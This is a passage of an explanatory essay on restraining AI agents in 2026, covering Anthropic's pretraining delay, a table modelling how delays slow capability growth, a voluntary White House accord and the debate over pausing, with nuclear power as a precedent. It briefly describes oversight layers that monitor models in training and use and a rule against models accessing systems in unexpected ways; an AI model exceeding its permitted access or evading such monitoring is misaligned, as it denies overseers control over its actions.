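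On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the text-prediction stage, for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and control its behaviour better, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

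Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait about 60 to 90 days.

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every five months, roughly the pace since 2023, and a new generation of models takes six months to build. A single delay would make AI less capable on any later date than it would otherwise have been, but progress would then continue at the old pace. Delaying every generation would slow progress permanently.

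| Delay | Reduction in task length after one delay | Doubling time if every generation has the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 5% | 5.3 months |
| 14 days | 6% | 5.4 months |
| Six weeks | 17% | 6.2 months |
| 90 days | 34% | 7.5 months |

These figures probably overstate the effects, because they assume a company makes no progress while it waits. Even with a 90-day wait in every generation, AI's abilities would double in less than eight months.

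*Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-listing documents, and the post accepts this as evidence that something did move, because a false statement there carries legal risk. Meanwhile, the company kept selling its agents and released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

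An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. Although the company eventually released the model, that would be real restraint under competition. The estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

### Self-policing

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of each company's board. The accord carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it.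 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

The companies have since agreed to deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This rule for how agents should behave assumes that companies will keep building them.

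In the example of the two companies, a promise with no penalty for breaking it barely changes the payoffs. An auditor's bad report could still drive away a company's customers or lead to a lawsuit, so the accord may have some effect. Amodei's proposals would go further by letting the authorities block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Such a law could stop particular systems, but as of early December it was only a proposal.

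The measures of 2026 therefore delayed some agents and kept one from customers, but they didn't end the development or sale of agents, and most of the companies' leaders weren't trying to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and he rejects the idea that it carries a fixed chance of disaster. He mostly means choices about how to build AI, and he considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

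Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. His plan could hold back more capable agents for a long time, but only if the two governments reached a deal and could enforce it.

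### Nuclear power as a precedent

People have held back other technologies despite what seemed to be strong incentives to use them. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power, which countries such as the United States used less after several well-known accidents. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear-armed countries than there are today. He believes that people avoid human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering mainly for ethical reasons.

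Nuclear power shows that a technology with clear commercial value can be restrained without being banned. Accidents and public opposition discouraged new reactors, but many existing ones kept running and still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity. If agents went the same way, they would still exist but do less of the world's work than their developers hope. Carlsmith adds that the retreat from nuclear power may have done more harm than good, so successful restraint isn't always wise.

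Most customers lost little in the retreat from nuclear power, because electricity from a gas-fired power station runs a fridge just as well as electricity from a reactor. If premise 3 is right, agents have no such substitute. A company that went back to tools would have to pay people to do the planning again, which would noticeably raise its costs.

Nuclear power was also easy to control. A reactor costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and stands in one place, where inspectors can visit it. Training a leading AI model is similar in some ways. Only a few companies can afford it, and they need huge data centres that a government could find and license. The kind of restraint that limited nuclear power could therefore work quite well against the next generation of models.

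Regulation would work much less well against agents built from existing models. A programmer can write a simple agent program in an afternoon, and some companies publish their models for anyone to download and run. Even a regulator that inspected every large data centre in the country could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.
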